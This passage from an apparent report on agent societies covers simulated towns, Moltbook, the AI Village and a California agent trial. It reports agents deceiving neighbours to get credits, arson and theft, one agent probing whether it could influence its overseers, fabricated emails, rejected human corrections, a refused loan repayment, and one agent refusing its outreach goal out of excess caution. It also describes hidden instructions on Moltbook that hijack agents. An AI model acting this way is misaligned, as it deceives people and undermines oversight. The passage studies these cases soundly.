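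Each run counts as one observation of the group, however many agents take part, because the agents influence one another. If collusion develops in 10% of runs, a trial of ten runs has a 35% chance of missing it, and a trial of 29 runs has a less than 5% chance. Trials also need careful design. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites a finding that 90% of studies of language-model societies break at least one principle of validity.

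The test should mainly measure the effect on people outside the suspected group. The clinic could decide in advance that no supplier's agents may lower other patients' chance of an appointment by more than five percentage points from the baseline, and check this separately for patients who have no agent. It should keep this measure apart from the signals that trigger penalties, so that agents can't pass the test just by avoiding those signals. If other patients' chance falls from 50% to 25%, the clinic has reason to suspend the supplier's agents, even if no message between them shows any sign of collusion.

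## Trying a design in a simulated society

Testing for collusion requires running many populations of agents under different conditions, which a clinic can't do with real appointments. In a simulated society, a designer can try out rules before anyone depends on them. But the outcome may come from how the designer set up the simulation rather than from the rules being tested.

### How to build one

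*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most elaborate simulations so far, a town whose agents ran for 15 days. Software keeps a record of where each agent is, what it owns and what it has done. At the start of an agent's turn, the software writes a prompt giving the agent's role, who is nearby, what it remembers and how much energy it has left. The model chooses an action. The software checks whether the action is possible, carries it out and updates the record.

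The designer has to choose seven things:

- The model makes the decisions. All the agents can share one model, or the designer can mix several.
- Memory carries experience from one turn to the next. Agents in the town had a log of events, a diary and a list of their relationships.
- A role is a short text in the agent's prompt, such as a description of a conflict mediator or a resource strategist.
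- Tools are the actions an agent can take. The town had more than 120, from writing blog posts to arson, and some worked only in certain places, such as voting at the town hall.
- Scarce resources give choices consequences. Agents lost energy constantly and needed credits to restore it. They earned credits by convincing the others that their work deserved a grant, and they died if their energy reached zero.
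- Voting lets agents change the rules. A proposal with 70% support could amend the constitution, add a tool or remove an agent.
- Logs record every action, message and vote, so researchers can trace how an outcome came about.

The approach goes back to Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose AI agents held a Valentine's Day party. The software scored each agent's memories for importance. Runs lasted a few simulated days, and the town had informal norms but no laws. Later projects used more agents, added formal rules and made it possible for agents to die.

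### Project Sid

*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, aimed to build an "AI civilization" in Minecraft. It defines a civilisation as an advanced society with highly developed institutions, as shown by specialised roles, organised government and progress in areas such as science, art and commerce. Altera considers this kind of progress the ultimate test of agents, because they will have to live alongside people and one another.

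Two problems held earlier agents back. Small errors build up, so an agent that wrongly says it is eating a bagel may later conclude that it doesn't need food. An agent's actions can also contradict its words. It might promise another agent a pickaxe but go exploring instead, and the other agent would then try to mine with a tool it never received.

Altera's architecture, called PIANO, runs ten modules at the same time, for tasks such as memory, speech and setting goals. One of them, the cognitive controller, receives a filtered summary of information from the other modules and makes the main decision. It then sends that decision to the modules for speech and movement, which keeps the agent's words and actions consistent. Another module compares an action's expected result with its actual result. Agents working alone collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour. In a four-hour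 run, 49 agents together found about 320, a third of all the items in the game.

To test whether agents would specialise, Altera put 30 agents with the same personality in a village and told them all to help make it efficient. Within 20 minutes they had taken on roles including farmer, miner, guard and engineer, according to a language model that inferred each agent's role from its goals. Their actions mostly fitted their roles. When Altera removed the module that tracked what other agents were doing, the roles became more alike and kept changing.

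The prompts explain part of this. Altera told agents to keep their current goal until they achieved it, which encourages stable roles, and the agents started with memories of where to find farmland, animals and ore. Scouts and strategists appeared only when Altera asked for a military village, and curators only when it asked for an artistic one. But nobody assigned jobs to individual agents, and the comparison without the tracking module is good evidence that agents divided up the work by watching one another.

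For the tax test, 25 agents lived under a law that required them to put 20% of their possessions in shared chests at regular intervals. Three other agents campaigned for or against the tax. Halfway through, the 25 commented on the law, an "election manager" agent turned the comments into amendments, and the agents voted on them. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell from about 20% to 9%. With pro-tax campaigners, payments rose. When Altera ignored the votes and left the law unchanged, payments stayed the same, so the campaigning alone didn't affect what agents paid.

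The agents paid the tax without police enforcement, but they didn't invent the tax, the constitution or the vote, and they received a signal when it was time to pay. Even the size of the tax cut came from a prompt, since an anti-tax campaigner's instructions specified a rate of around 5–10%. The test shows that agents can follow and amend a law that someone gives them, but not that they would create one.

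The religion test used a single run with 500 agents. Altera instructed 20 of them to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion about a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and counted any other agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert. The number of converts was still rising after two hours. However, an agent that mocked the religion would have counted as a convert, and the total could never fall because converts were counted permanently.

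The same run produced other, less scripted fashions, with agents in one town often talking about the environment and those in another preferring pranks. Altera also ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but this overloaded the game server and some agents stopped responding at times, so the published results come from smaller runs. Altera acknowledges that its agents lacked a strong drive to survive, and that models trained on human knowledge can't show how democracy or money would arise from nothing.

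### Five towns with different models

Agents in Emergence World had to keep themselves alive. Akkil and colleagues set up five towns with the same ten roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and varied only the models. Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Gemini and three Grok agents. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the software let agents commit them.

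The researchers described each town with eleven indicators. The table shows ten of them. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World* web page, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of ten | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Votes | 332, 98% in favour | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | Few, mostly in favour | None | Most of any town, about 55% in favour |
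| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| Tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Inequality of credits (Gini index) | 0.48 | 0.51 | No survivors | No survivors | 0.59 |
| Credits given away per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | No survivors | No survivors | 4.44 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
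| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| New tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining indicator covers the relationships that agents declared, such as collaborator, rival or romantic partner. Gemini's agents declared 43 of the 90 possible links, while GPT-5-mini's declared only one. The mixed town used 12 of the 20 types of relationship, and the Claude town used five.

No single indicator is enough to judge a town. The GPT-5-mini town had nearly as few crimes as the Claude town, but its agents failed to earn the credits they needed and all died within a week. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but the Grok town lasted only about four days, and both had about 46 crimes a day.

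The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent one, when records showed it had credits left. The count exaggerates the difference between towns, because the same lie told to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and agents that live longer have more time to lie. Claude's agents also approved almost every measure, including twelve on the first day. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping.

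The language model that searched the logs for deception often made mistakes. It flagged 28 messages in the mixed town, and the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the others accurately reported another agent's crimes. Counting offers to buy votes would have been just as misleading, because Grok's agents made about 25, but only two trades went through across all five towns.

These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the numbers varied but the broad outcomes were similar. The published crime totals for the mixed town also conflict, with 352 in one place and 237 in the count by agent. The ranking of the models is therefore weaker evidence than the wide gap between a town where everyone survived and one where everyone died.

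All four models were cheaper versions even at the time, and newer models have since overtaken them. The code repository for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* lists a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) reports that this season was under way by July 2026. In late November, Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) still described the project using first-season results.

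Emergence World's prompts also encouraged some of the conflict. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it also warned that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's instructions recommended "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's role included taking what it could. The crimes therefore show how differently four models reacted to the same encouragement, but they aren't evidence that agents turn violent without it.

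### What changed in the mixed town

Every model behaved differently in the mixed town than in its own. The share of actions that broke the rules fell from 4.6% to 0.4% for Grok agents and from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents, but rose from 0.4% to 0.5% for GPT-5-mini agents. Claude agents, which had broken no rules in their own town, broke them in three of 8,168 actions.

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. That may well be true, but most of this comparison can't show it, because Grok's roles also differed between the towns. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok town, including the conflict mediator, but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town. The Grok agents in the mixed town may have committed fewer crimes because of their roles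 rather than their calmer neighbours.

The researchers reply that the model mattered more than the role. The same "risk researcher", Kade, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions as a Grok agent in the Grok town and in 0.07% as a Claude agent in the mixed town. This is evidence that models differ, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the neighbours. Running several mixed towns and rotating the models among the roles would isolate that effect.

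Kade's own history is better evidence, since Kade had the same model and role in both towns. It committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The neighbours clearly made a difference, but Kade was retaliating for the fires rather than picking up its neighbours' habits.

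By the paper's count, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the crimes in the mixed town. Huxiu reports that the two had declared each other romantic partners and that the town expelled both by four votes to one. Mira cast the deciding vote against itself, calling this in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Crime in this town levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents had reached a natural limit or learned restraint, but a simpler explanation is that the worst offenders had gone and few agents were left.

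The mixed town also produced more constructive behaviour. A Claude agent called Lovely analysed 2,110 logged actions, published four predictions with probabilities and built a monument to agents that had died. The prompts encouraged this too, through praise for scientific discovery and a request that Lovely preserve the town's history, but the particular study and monument were Lovely's own ideas.

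### How often the result is built in

Other simulations have similar problems. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers against six principles. The percentages below leave out studies that didn't report enough to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85.4% |
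| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry experience from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't recognise the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six principles. An agent that recognises a famous experiment may simply act out the textbook result, so the reviewers gave each study's instructions to six leading models and asked what the study was about. The models were right 65.2% of the time. Older models were right 50.8% of the time in an earlier review of 39 papers, so the problem may be getting worse, although the two reviews covered different studies.

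Models recognised simple games most easily. Open-ended societies passed the recognition test much more often, at 87.5%, but none of the ten in the review had its results compared with human data.

The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards a result. This figure is less reliable, because the share of studies that passed ranged from 28% to 73% depending on the model. The models also tended to classify ordinary personality descriptions as steering, and they agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

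The reviewers then reran five experiments after fixing the flaws they had found.

| Experiment | What the original told agents | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | To favour information that fitted their beliefs | The share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Who liked and disliked whom | "Balanced" groups of three, such as two friends with a shared enemy, fell from 61% to 34% |
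| Passing on a message | To be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the crowd | How many others had chosen each answer | Agents followed the crowd less |
| Making friends | How many friends each agent had | A few agents still had far more friends than the rest |

Four of the five effects changed, but most of them weakened without disappearing. In the message experiment, which changed the most, agents given no instruction about accuracy did no better, statistically, than agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. The reviewers picked experiments with a known flaw and published code, so the reruns don't show how many of the other 571 studies would change.

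### What simulations are good for

The main argument for simulation is that it allows experiments that would be unethical or impossible with people. Van Duijn and colleagues cite AgentSociety as an example, which researchers have used to study inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane. Researchers can repeat such a simulation and change any step. According to Huxiu, a 2025 position paper also recommends simulations as pilots for human experiments, and as a way to see how different groups might react to a policy before a government introduces it.

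Supporters often accept much of the criticism and make more modest claims for the method. Van Duijn and colleagues regard simulations as a way to generate hypotheses and try out experiments, not as a replacement for field studies. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly argues that simulations should help explain social patterns, not reproduce reality in detail.

Some uses don't require realistic agents. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that gives a planned study to 50 simulated participants and examines their reasoning to see whether different groups understand a question the same way. If this reveals an ambiguity, the researcher can fix the question before asking real people.

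Predicting what people will do is much harder. The simulated citizens, for example, reversed a real panel's decision on nuclear reactors. *UnexpectedParrots* cites a study in which different models gave very different answers when given identical descriptions of people. Only one model reproduced the expected finding that economists are less affected than other people by how a choice is worded. Comparing simulated answers with real ones can expose such errors. For the recognition problem, *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts that predate the experiments.

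Designers of agent societies often want to predict the behaviour of AI agents rather than people. Someone planning a market for AI agents, for example, can simulate it with the same models that will take part. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies of this kind because they make no claim about people. The simulation still has to match the planned market in its prompts, tools, incentives and mix of models. If the agents act for people, it also needs realistic instructions from those people.

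Another remaining problem is that an agent may behave better when it knows it is in a test than it would at work. Emergence World's prompts mentioned the simulation. According to Emergence AI, the agent Mira tested whether its public posts could influence the people running the experiment, so at least Mira acted as though people were watching.

### Designing a sound trial

Before using a simulation to predict how new rules will work, the clinic should check that the simulation can reproduce current results. A simulation of the telephone system should come close to the actual share of patients who get an appointment within a week, which is 70% overall, and to the shares for groups such as older patients. The clinic could adjust the simulation using January's records and then check it against February's. If the simulation doesn't match February's records, the clinic should put little trust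 in its predictions about the new system.

The new rules also need a neutral baseline, a run in which the same agents act without those rules and have roles that encourage neither conflict nor cooperation. It helps to repeat the simulation with simple programs in place of the language models. *SocioVerse2* (2026) runs classic social simulations both with language models and with hand-written rules, giving each the same information and possible actions. If simple programs produce the same waiting times at the clinic, the result probably comes from the booking rules rather than anything particular to the language models.

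Small choices that shouldn't matter also need testing. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) points out that open-ended simulations involve more choices about memory, communication and feedback, and so have more variations to check. The clinic could reword the prompts, change how much agents remember and rotate the models among the patients. *The PIMMUR Principles* reworded the prompts in two of its reruns, and the main findings held. The clinic could also ask several models to guess the trial's purpose from the prompts, and rewrite any prompts that reveal it.

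Comparing two designs takes many runs. If one succeeds in 90% of runs and the other in 60%, the clinic would need about 32 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs as long and detailed as Emergence World's would be expensive, so a simpler simulation repeated many times may be more useful.

The clinic should write down its predictions, its measures and the number of runs before it starts. Akkil and colleagues chose labels such as "shared hallucination" for their towns after seeing how the towns turned out. They also suggest that the first week is enough to predict a town's outcome, but they noticed this only in finished runs. A proper test would predict the outcomes of new runs after one week and check those predictions when the runs end.

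For its own trial, the clinic might predict that in at least 28 of 32 runs, at least 90% of patients will get an appointment within a week, and that patients without an agent will wait no longer than they do now. If both predictions hold, the clinic can start a small pilot with real patients and compare their waiting times with the simulated ones.

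## Watching agent societies on the open internet and in communities

An agent's mistakes in a simulated town harm only other agents, but agents outside simulations deal with strangers, working websites and sometimes real money. The best-documented cases so far are the AI-only social network Moltbook; the AI Village, a small group that has worked together for over a year; and a temporary community in California whose residents had personal agents. None had a control group, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens or why.

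### Moltbook

In January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Many of the agents also work as personal or coding assistants, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

Moltbook's homepage has advertised more than 2.8 million agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected data from the site for its first 61 days and found 175,036 agents, about 6% of that number. The site limits how many comments a researcher can retrieve, so the true figure may be higher, but most registered agents seem to have shown no visible activity.

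Every agent follows some human instructions. Owners write text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that agents are more like programmable personas than independent actors. Some owners probably control their agents closely, while others give them a lot of freedom.

The public record doesn't show who was behind a post, so *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used timing to try to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones. An agent on an automatic schedule posts at regular intervals, and a person who steps in makes the intervals irregular. The paper measures this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours, a standard deviation of one hour gives 0.25 and one of six hours gives 1.5. When Moltbook reset its login tokens, agents with regular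 timing couldn't return until their owners noticed and reconnected them, which supports the method.

The most famous posts, about AI consciousness, made international news, and a cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the idea that machines had become sentient. *The Moltbook Illusion* traced this story to agents with clear signs of human involvement. Timing can't show whether a human was involved in every post, because an owner could dictate what an agent posts even when it posts on a regular schedule.

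There is little sign that agents influenced one another through lasting relationships. When one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the other almost never commented back, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. Conversations also faded fast. Threads started by autonomous agents had a half-life of 0.72 levels of reply, and those started with human involvement had one of 0.58. At those rates, only about 38% and 30% of the starting level, respectively, would remain one reply down.

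*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two explanations for such patterns. Moltbook may be a thin imitation of human social media, or agents may have a social life that looks very different from ours. An agent can also read a post and change its behaviour without replying. To detect that, researchers would need to know which posts each agent had read and compare its later posts with those of similar agents that hadn't read them.

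Moltbook's security failures are easier to establish. People got past the checks meant to admit only agents, then posted large amounts of spam and hid instructions in posts to hijack any agent that read them. An agent that also handles its owner's email would be a valuable target for such an attack. The leak of 1.5 million access tokens added to the risk, because anyone who holds an agent's token can act as that agent.

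Harmful posts on Moltbook are weak evidence that agents want to do harm, because an owner can configure an agent to spam or manipulate, as *When Agents Talk* points out. Holding operators accountable, as Törnberg proposes, would require a way to trace each account to a person or company.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, started the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. It had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day by the time of Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and they all share a chat. The organisers usually set a new goal every week. Binksmith says in *How the AI Village works* that they otherwise send one to four steering messages a week.

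The agents have achieved some of these goals. In 2025 they raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to a San Francisco park for an event, both with help from people in the chat. After the organisers closed the chat to people, the agents sold about $200 of merchandise and one attracted 98 subscribers to its blog. The agents also recruited 39 participants for an experiment they designed, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* But they needed 126, and according to AI Digest's log they never assigned anyone to the experiment's 18 conditions, so they couldn't analyse the results.

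More capable agents didn't always achieve more. A second fundraiser in 2026 brought in only $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this mainly to a loss of public interest, but the agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Tekofsky reports that single agents given the same goals were typically about as effective as the whole village. The organisers tried this only a few times, but the result fits the controlled experiments in which groups often failed to beat one agent.

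#### How errors spread

While planning the park event, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts. The list didn't exist, but the other agents agreed that it did, and the group lost more than eight hours as a result. Sharing information also helped in a gaming competition, where agents that copied their rivals' choice of game scored higher than they would have alone.

The agents' memory makes false beliefs hard to remove. After about 40 actions, an agent writes notes for itself and starts again with only those notes and some recent messages. Kozobarich explains that repeated summaries tend to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts about it. Other agents then build on the conclusion as if someone had checked it.

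One such claim became more exaggerated as the agents repeated it. They had built a website to help people find out which benefits they qualify for, and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined, probably with an automatic reply. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their site was useful, and eventually told other organisations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

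Human correction sometimes failed too. The agents once spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, they decided the people were misleading them, and an agent who later wrote a history of the village praised the group for trusting its own experience. A designer who relies on human oversight can't assume that agents will trust a correction over their shared notes.

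#### Effects on outsiders

Over two weeks in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

On Christmas Day, the organisers asked the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and one sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, which infuriated him. Willison traced the email to the AI Village and argued that thanks from an AI system can't feel meaningful. Gizmodo reports that Binksmith acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

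In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay about 5,000 units of play money it had borrowed on Manifold Markets, a prediction website. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a post about the loan, and most of the details come from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, an account by a viewer, floomf2653, based on the village's recordings. Opus had bet on a tennis player after imagining that he had won two major titles. It planned to repay the loan by selling its bets, until someone broke into its account. GLM-5.2, an agent responsible for the other agents' well-being, then described requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Opus wrote itself a note to ignore all such pressure, and the next day it said it wouldn't repay even if someone gave it the money.

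floomf2653 believes that GLM-5.2's warnings helped change Opus's mind. The order of events fits, though nobody can rerun them without GLM-5.2 to check. If the account is right, an agent assigned to protect its colleagues made one of them less trustworthy to outsiders.

#### How the organisers responded

The organisers stepped in during the agents' experiment to stop them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. They removed o3 after it had given false information for months. After the emails, they told agents not to send unsolicited messages, and later made them request approval before contacting people. The organisers approve a message only if it would substantially benefit the recipient.

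Agents can still reply to people and contact other AIs without approval. The rule also can't make an agent keep its promises. Some agents became more cautious than the rule requires. AI Village reported in August 2026 that one GPT-5.6 agent had filled its memory with reasons not to message anyone, even though its goal was outreach to other AI agents.

Monitoring the agents' reasoning would have caught only some of the falsehoods. Tekofsky and colleagues searched 109,000 summaries of that reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. In other cases, agents made false claims without any sign that they meant to deceive.

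The village has only one copy of each model, so its records can't show whether a behaviour comes from the model's general tendencies or from that copy's history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, noted repeated errors in its memory and then blamed software bugs for its own misplaced clicks. A fresh copy might not have done so. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists invented information and unproductive loops among the village's persistent problems, but notes a meaningful improvement in models from late 2025.

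### The California trial

The AI Village's organisers set shared goals for its agents. In June 2026, Edge City and the Cosmos Institute instead gave agents to individual people at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long community of technologists, scientists and artists in Healdsburg, California. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* records 4,866 messages from participants to 239 agents, or about 20 per agent.

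The agents could recommend events, sign people up for them, search the community's records and look for people their principals might like to meet. Participants told their agents about 505 things they wanted, from a co-founder to a new home for a large dog. Index Network built the matching system, which used these wishes and people's profiles to find possible pairs. Each pair's agents then discussed whether an introduction made sense, and the system suggested it to the people only if both agents agreed.

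| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible matches | 9,688 | |
| Introductions suggested to people | 572 | 5.9% |
| Introductions both people accepted | 147 | 25.7% |

An accepted introduction means two people started chatting. Huxiu's summary describes the 147 accepted introductions as face-to-face meetings, but the organisers don't say how many pairs met in person. If every pair came from the 239 participants, each participant had about 1.2 accepted introductions on average.

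The agents did save people a lot of searching. They held 11,593 negotiations, and those that led to an accepted introduction took a median of 4.9 seconds. The median time from finding a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours. Human attention soon became the limit, as Krier's critics might have expected. One participant heard from four or five people after a single talk and found it a burden to arrange meetings with them all.

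The agents also used up a shared supply of computing credits, although each was only trying to help its own principal. The problem in the example of the ten agents sharing computing capacity thus occurred in a real community.

#### Representation and identity

Some agents invented details about the people they represented. An early tester found that an agent had written an interesting but false summary of their life. Other agents credited the people they represented with ideas those people had never had. These errors matter more in an introduction than in a restaurant recommendation, because someone may rely on them when deciding whom to meet.

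A resident built a public forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a charter for themselves. Huxiu describes a dispute there on 13 June, when two apparently different agents, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, took part in the same discussion, but the records showed that both posts came from one account. If the forum had been voting on the charter, one participant could have voted twice. The trial had access to World ID, a service that checks whether a real person stands behind an agent, but this check prevents double voting only if the forum also limits each person to one vote.

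On 18 June, an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions and selling them. Other agents objected that this would turn a community's conversations into a commercial product. They could argue about it on the forum, but neither account shows that the charter gave anyone the power to decide.

Agents also helped distribute a real community fund. Residents created 82 AI representatives, which assessed 35 proposals and estimated how much value each additional amount of money would bring. An optimisation program combined the estimates and allocated $10,000 in ten rounds. One resident said their representative had voted much as they would have, while another corrected a vote. The residents never confirmed the final allocation, so the trial can't show whether they would have chosen it as a group.

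### Whether people were better off

None of these cases answers this question, though the California trial came closest to addressing it. The table compares the measurements from each case with those from the simulated towns.

| Case | What the researchers or organisers measured | Closest evidence of a benefit to people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated towns | Agents' roles, survival, votes and crimes | None, because the agents represented nobody |
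| Moltbook | Posts, replies, timing and spam | None |
| AI Village | Money raised, sales, subscribers and attendance | About $2,500 for charity and an event for 23 people |
| California trial | Messages, matches and accepted introductions | 147 new conversations and comments from participants |

The AI Village's results also came with downsides, including wasted time for the people who received its emails. By June 2026 it cost about $10,000 a month to run, which would make it a poor charity. Its organisers run it to learn about agents, and the lessons may be worth the money, but that is a different benefit from helping the people it deals with.

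In California, some participants were enthusiastic. One said that asking the agent instead of reading documents had made the stay much easier. Others found the system frustrating. The quotations don't show how common either view was. Edge Esmeralda (2026), the plan published before the trial, promised surveys at the start and end, a public dataset by September and a paper by October. It also predicted that people with active agents would make more new connections than those with dormant ones. The organisers' report includes neither survey results nor this comparison, and it leaves it to a future trial to examine whether introductions lead to useful relationships.

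Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since sociable people may use their agents more. In a better trial, the organisers would offer agents to a random half of the participants for the first two weeks, then survey everyone about their new friendships, collaborations and free time before offering agents to the other half. Because one person's introductions can fill another's schedule, the organisers would also need to compare the whole community with a similar one without agents. Both communities would have to resemble the people the designer wants to help. Edge City attracts unusually many people who build technology, so its residents would probably cope better with a faulty agent than a clinic's patients would.

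### Whether any of them is a full agent society

Lee and colleagues conclude that no full agent society exists yet, based on how existing systems score on their four properties. The table summarises their main judgements, and a dash means they make no clear judgement.

| System | Individualised objectives | Rules and governance | Autonomy | Scale and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Missing | – | Present | Too small |
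| AgentSociety, with 10,000 agents | Largely missing | Largely missing | – | Present |
| Simulated Cournot markets | Present | Present where someone enforces rules | Partial | Too small |
| Moltbook | Limited evidence | – | Limited evidence | Strong |

The studies of Moltbook support this caution about its agents' autonomy, since humans were involved in producing its most famous story. They also give reason to doubt its high score for scale and complexity, because its agents almost never return a comment and so have little sustained interaction.

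Lee and colleagues don't assess the AI Village or the California trial, but by their definitions the village is strong on autonomy, because its agents work for days with little human steering. It also has some rules, such as the one on contacting people. Its agents often share a goal, but they had separate goals in the round that included the loan. Opus refused to repay the loan partly because repayment would have worked against its own goal. With only 27 agents, the village is probably too small to count.

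The California trial is the best example of individualised objectives, because each agent served a different person. The agents negotiated without supervision, but both people had to accept each introduction. The trial's rules were less developed. Participants also had to verify their identity, but there was no clear procedure for disputes between agents.

These two cases narrow the gap but don't change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues set no minimum size, so someone could argue that 239 agents are enough. The stronger objection is that the agents interacted little, since 82% of their negotiations ended within two exchanges.

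## Deciding whether to go ahead

A design could pass every test described so far and still be a bad idea. Its designers may not know enough about the lives it will affect. People may lose influence over the system because it works well. The designers may also have no right to set it up.

### What a planner cannot know

In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no one can gather all the knowledge an economy runs on. Much of it is what particular people know about their own circumstances, as when a shipper knows that a vessel is sailing half-empty. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

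James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes what can happen when planners ignore local knowledge. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could easily count and measure. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and dead wood that the soil needed. Scott also discusses strikes in which workers follow the official rules exactly. Work slows drastically because the rules don't cover everything people do to keep it going.

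The usual reply is that general rules don't require local knowledge. Contract law doesn't specify who should trade what, and Hayek defended rules that apply to everyone and leave people to pursue their own ends. Krier even uses Hayek's argument to support agents, because they could learn from people what officials can't.

That depends on people being able to tell their agents what matters to them. Krier expects unspoken wishes, such as for quiet around a newborn, to become prices that machines can read. A wish that nobody mentions would be left out of the bargaining, as the undergrowth was left out of the foresters' plans. Krier also wants rules on noise and kerb use to adjust continuously. But people rely on general rules to plan. A café owner deciding whether to buy outdoor tables needs to know next year's noise limit.

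The reply works for a designer who sets rules for contracts or appointments and lets people leave, but much less well for one who wants to shape civilisation. A designer who keeps adjusting the rules until inequality reaches a target has chosen the outcome, and has to predict how millions of people will respond. The clinic has a target too, but its designer can spot a wrong guess in the next month's waiting times and compare the results with other clinics. There is no second civilisation to compare ours with, and some effects on it, such as whether children learn to settle their own disputes, could take decades to appear.

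Ruan's advice to build institutions early faces a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are obvious, the technology is hard to change. A sensible response is to adopt early only the measures that keep later changes possible, such as reliable records and expiry dates for rules.

### Gradual disempowerment

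Another objection applies even to agents that do their jobs well, and better knowledge wouldn't answer it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's contributions. If AI replaces those contributions, that reason for serving people weakens.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence comes more from simply being needed. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Firms sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily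 ignore them. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 of every 100 units of a state's revenue. A strike by half the workforce would cost the state about 40 units. If taxes on AI companies later provide 90 units and wages only 10, the same strike would cost about 5. Citizens would still have their votes, but striking would give them much less power to make the state respect those votes.

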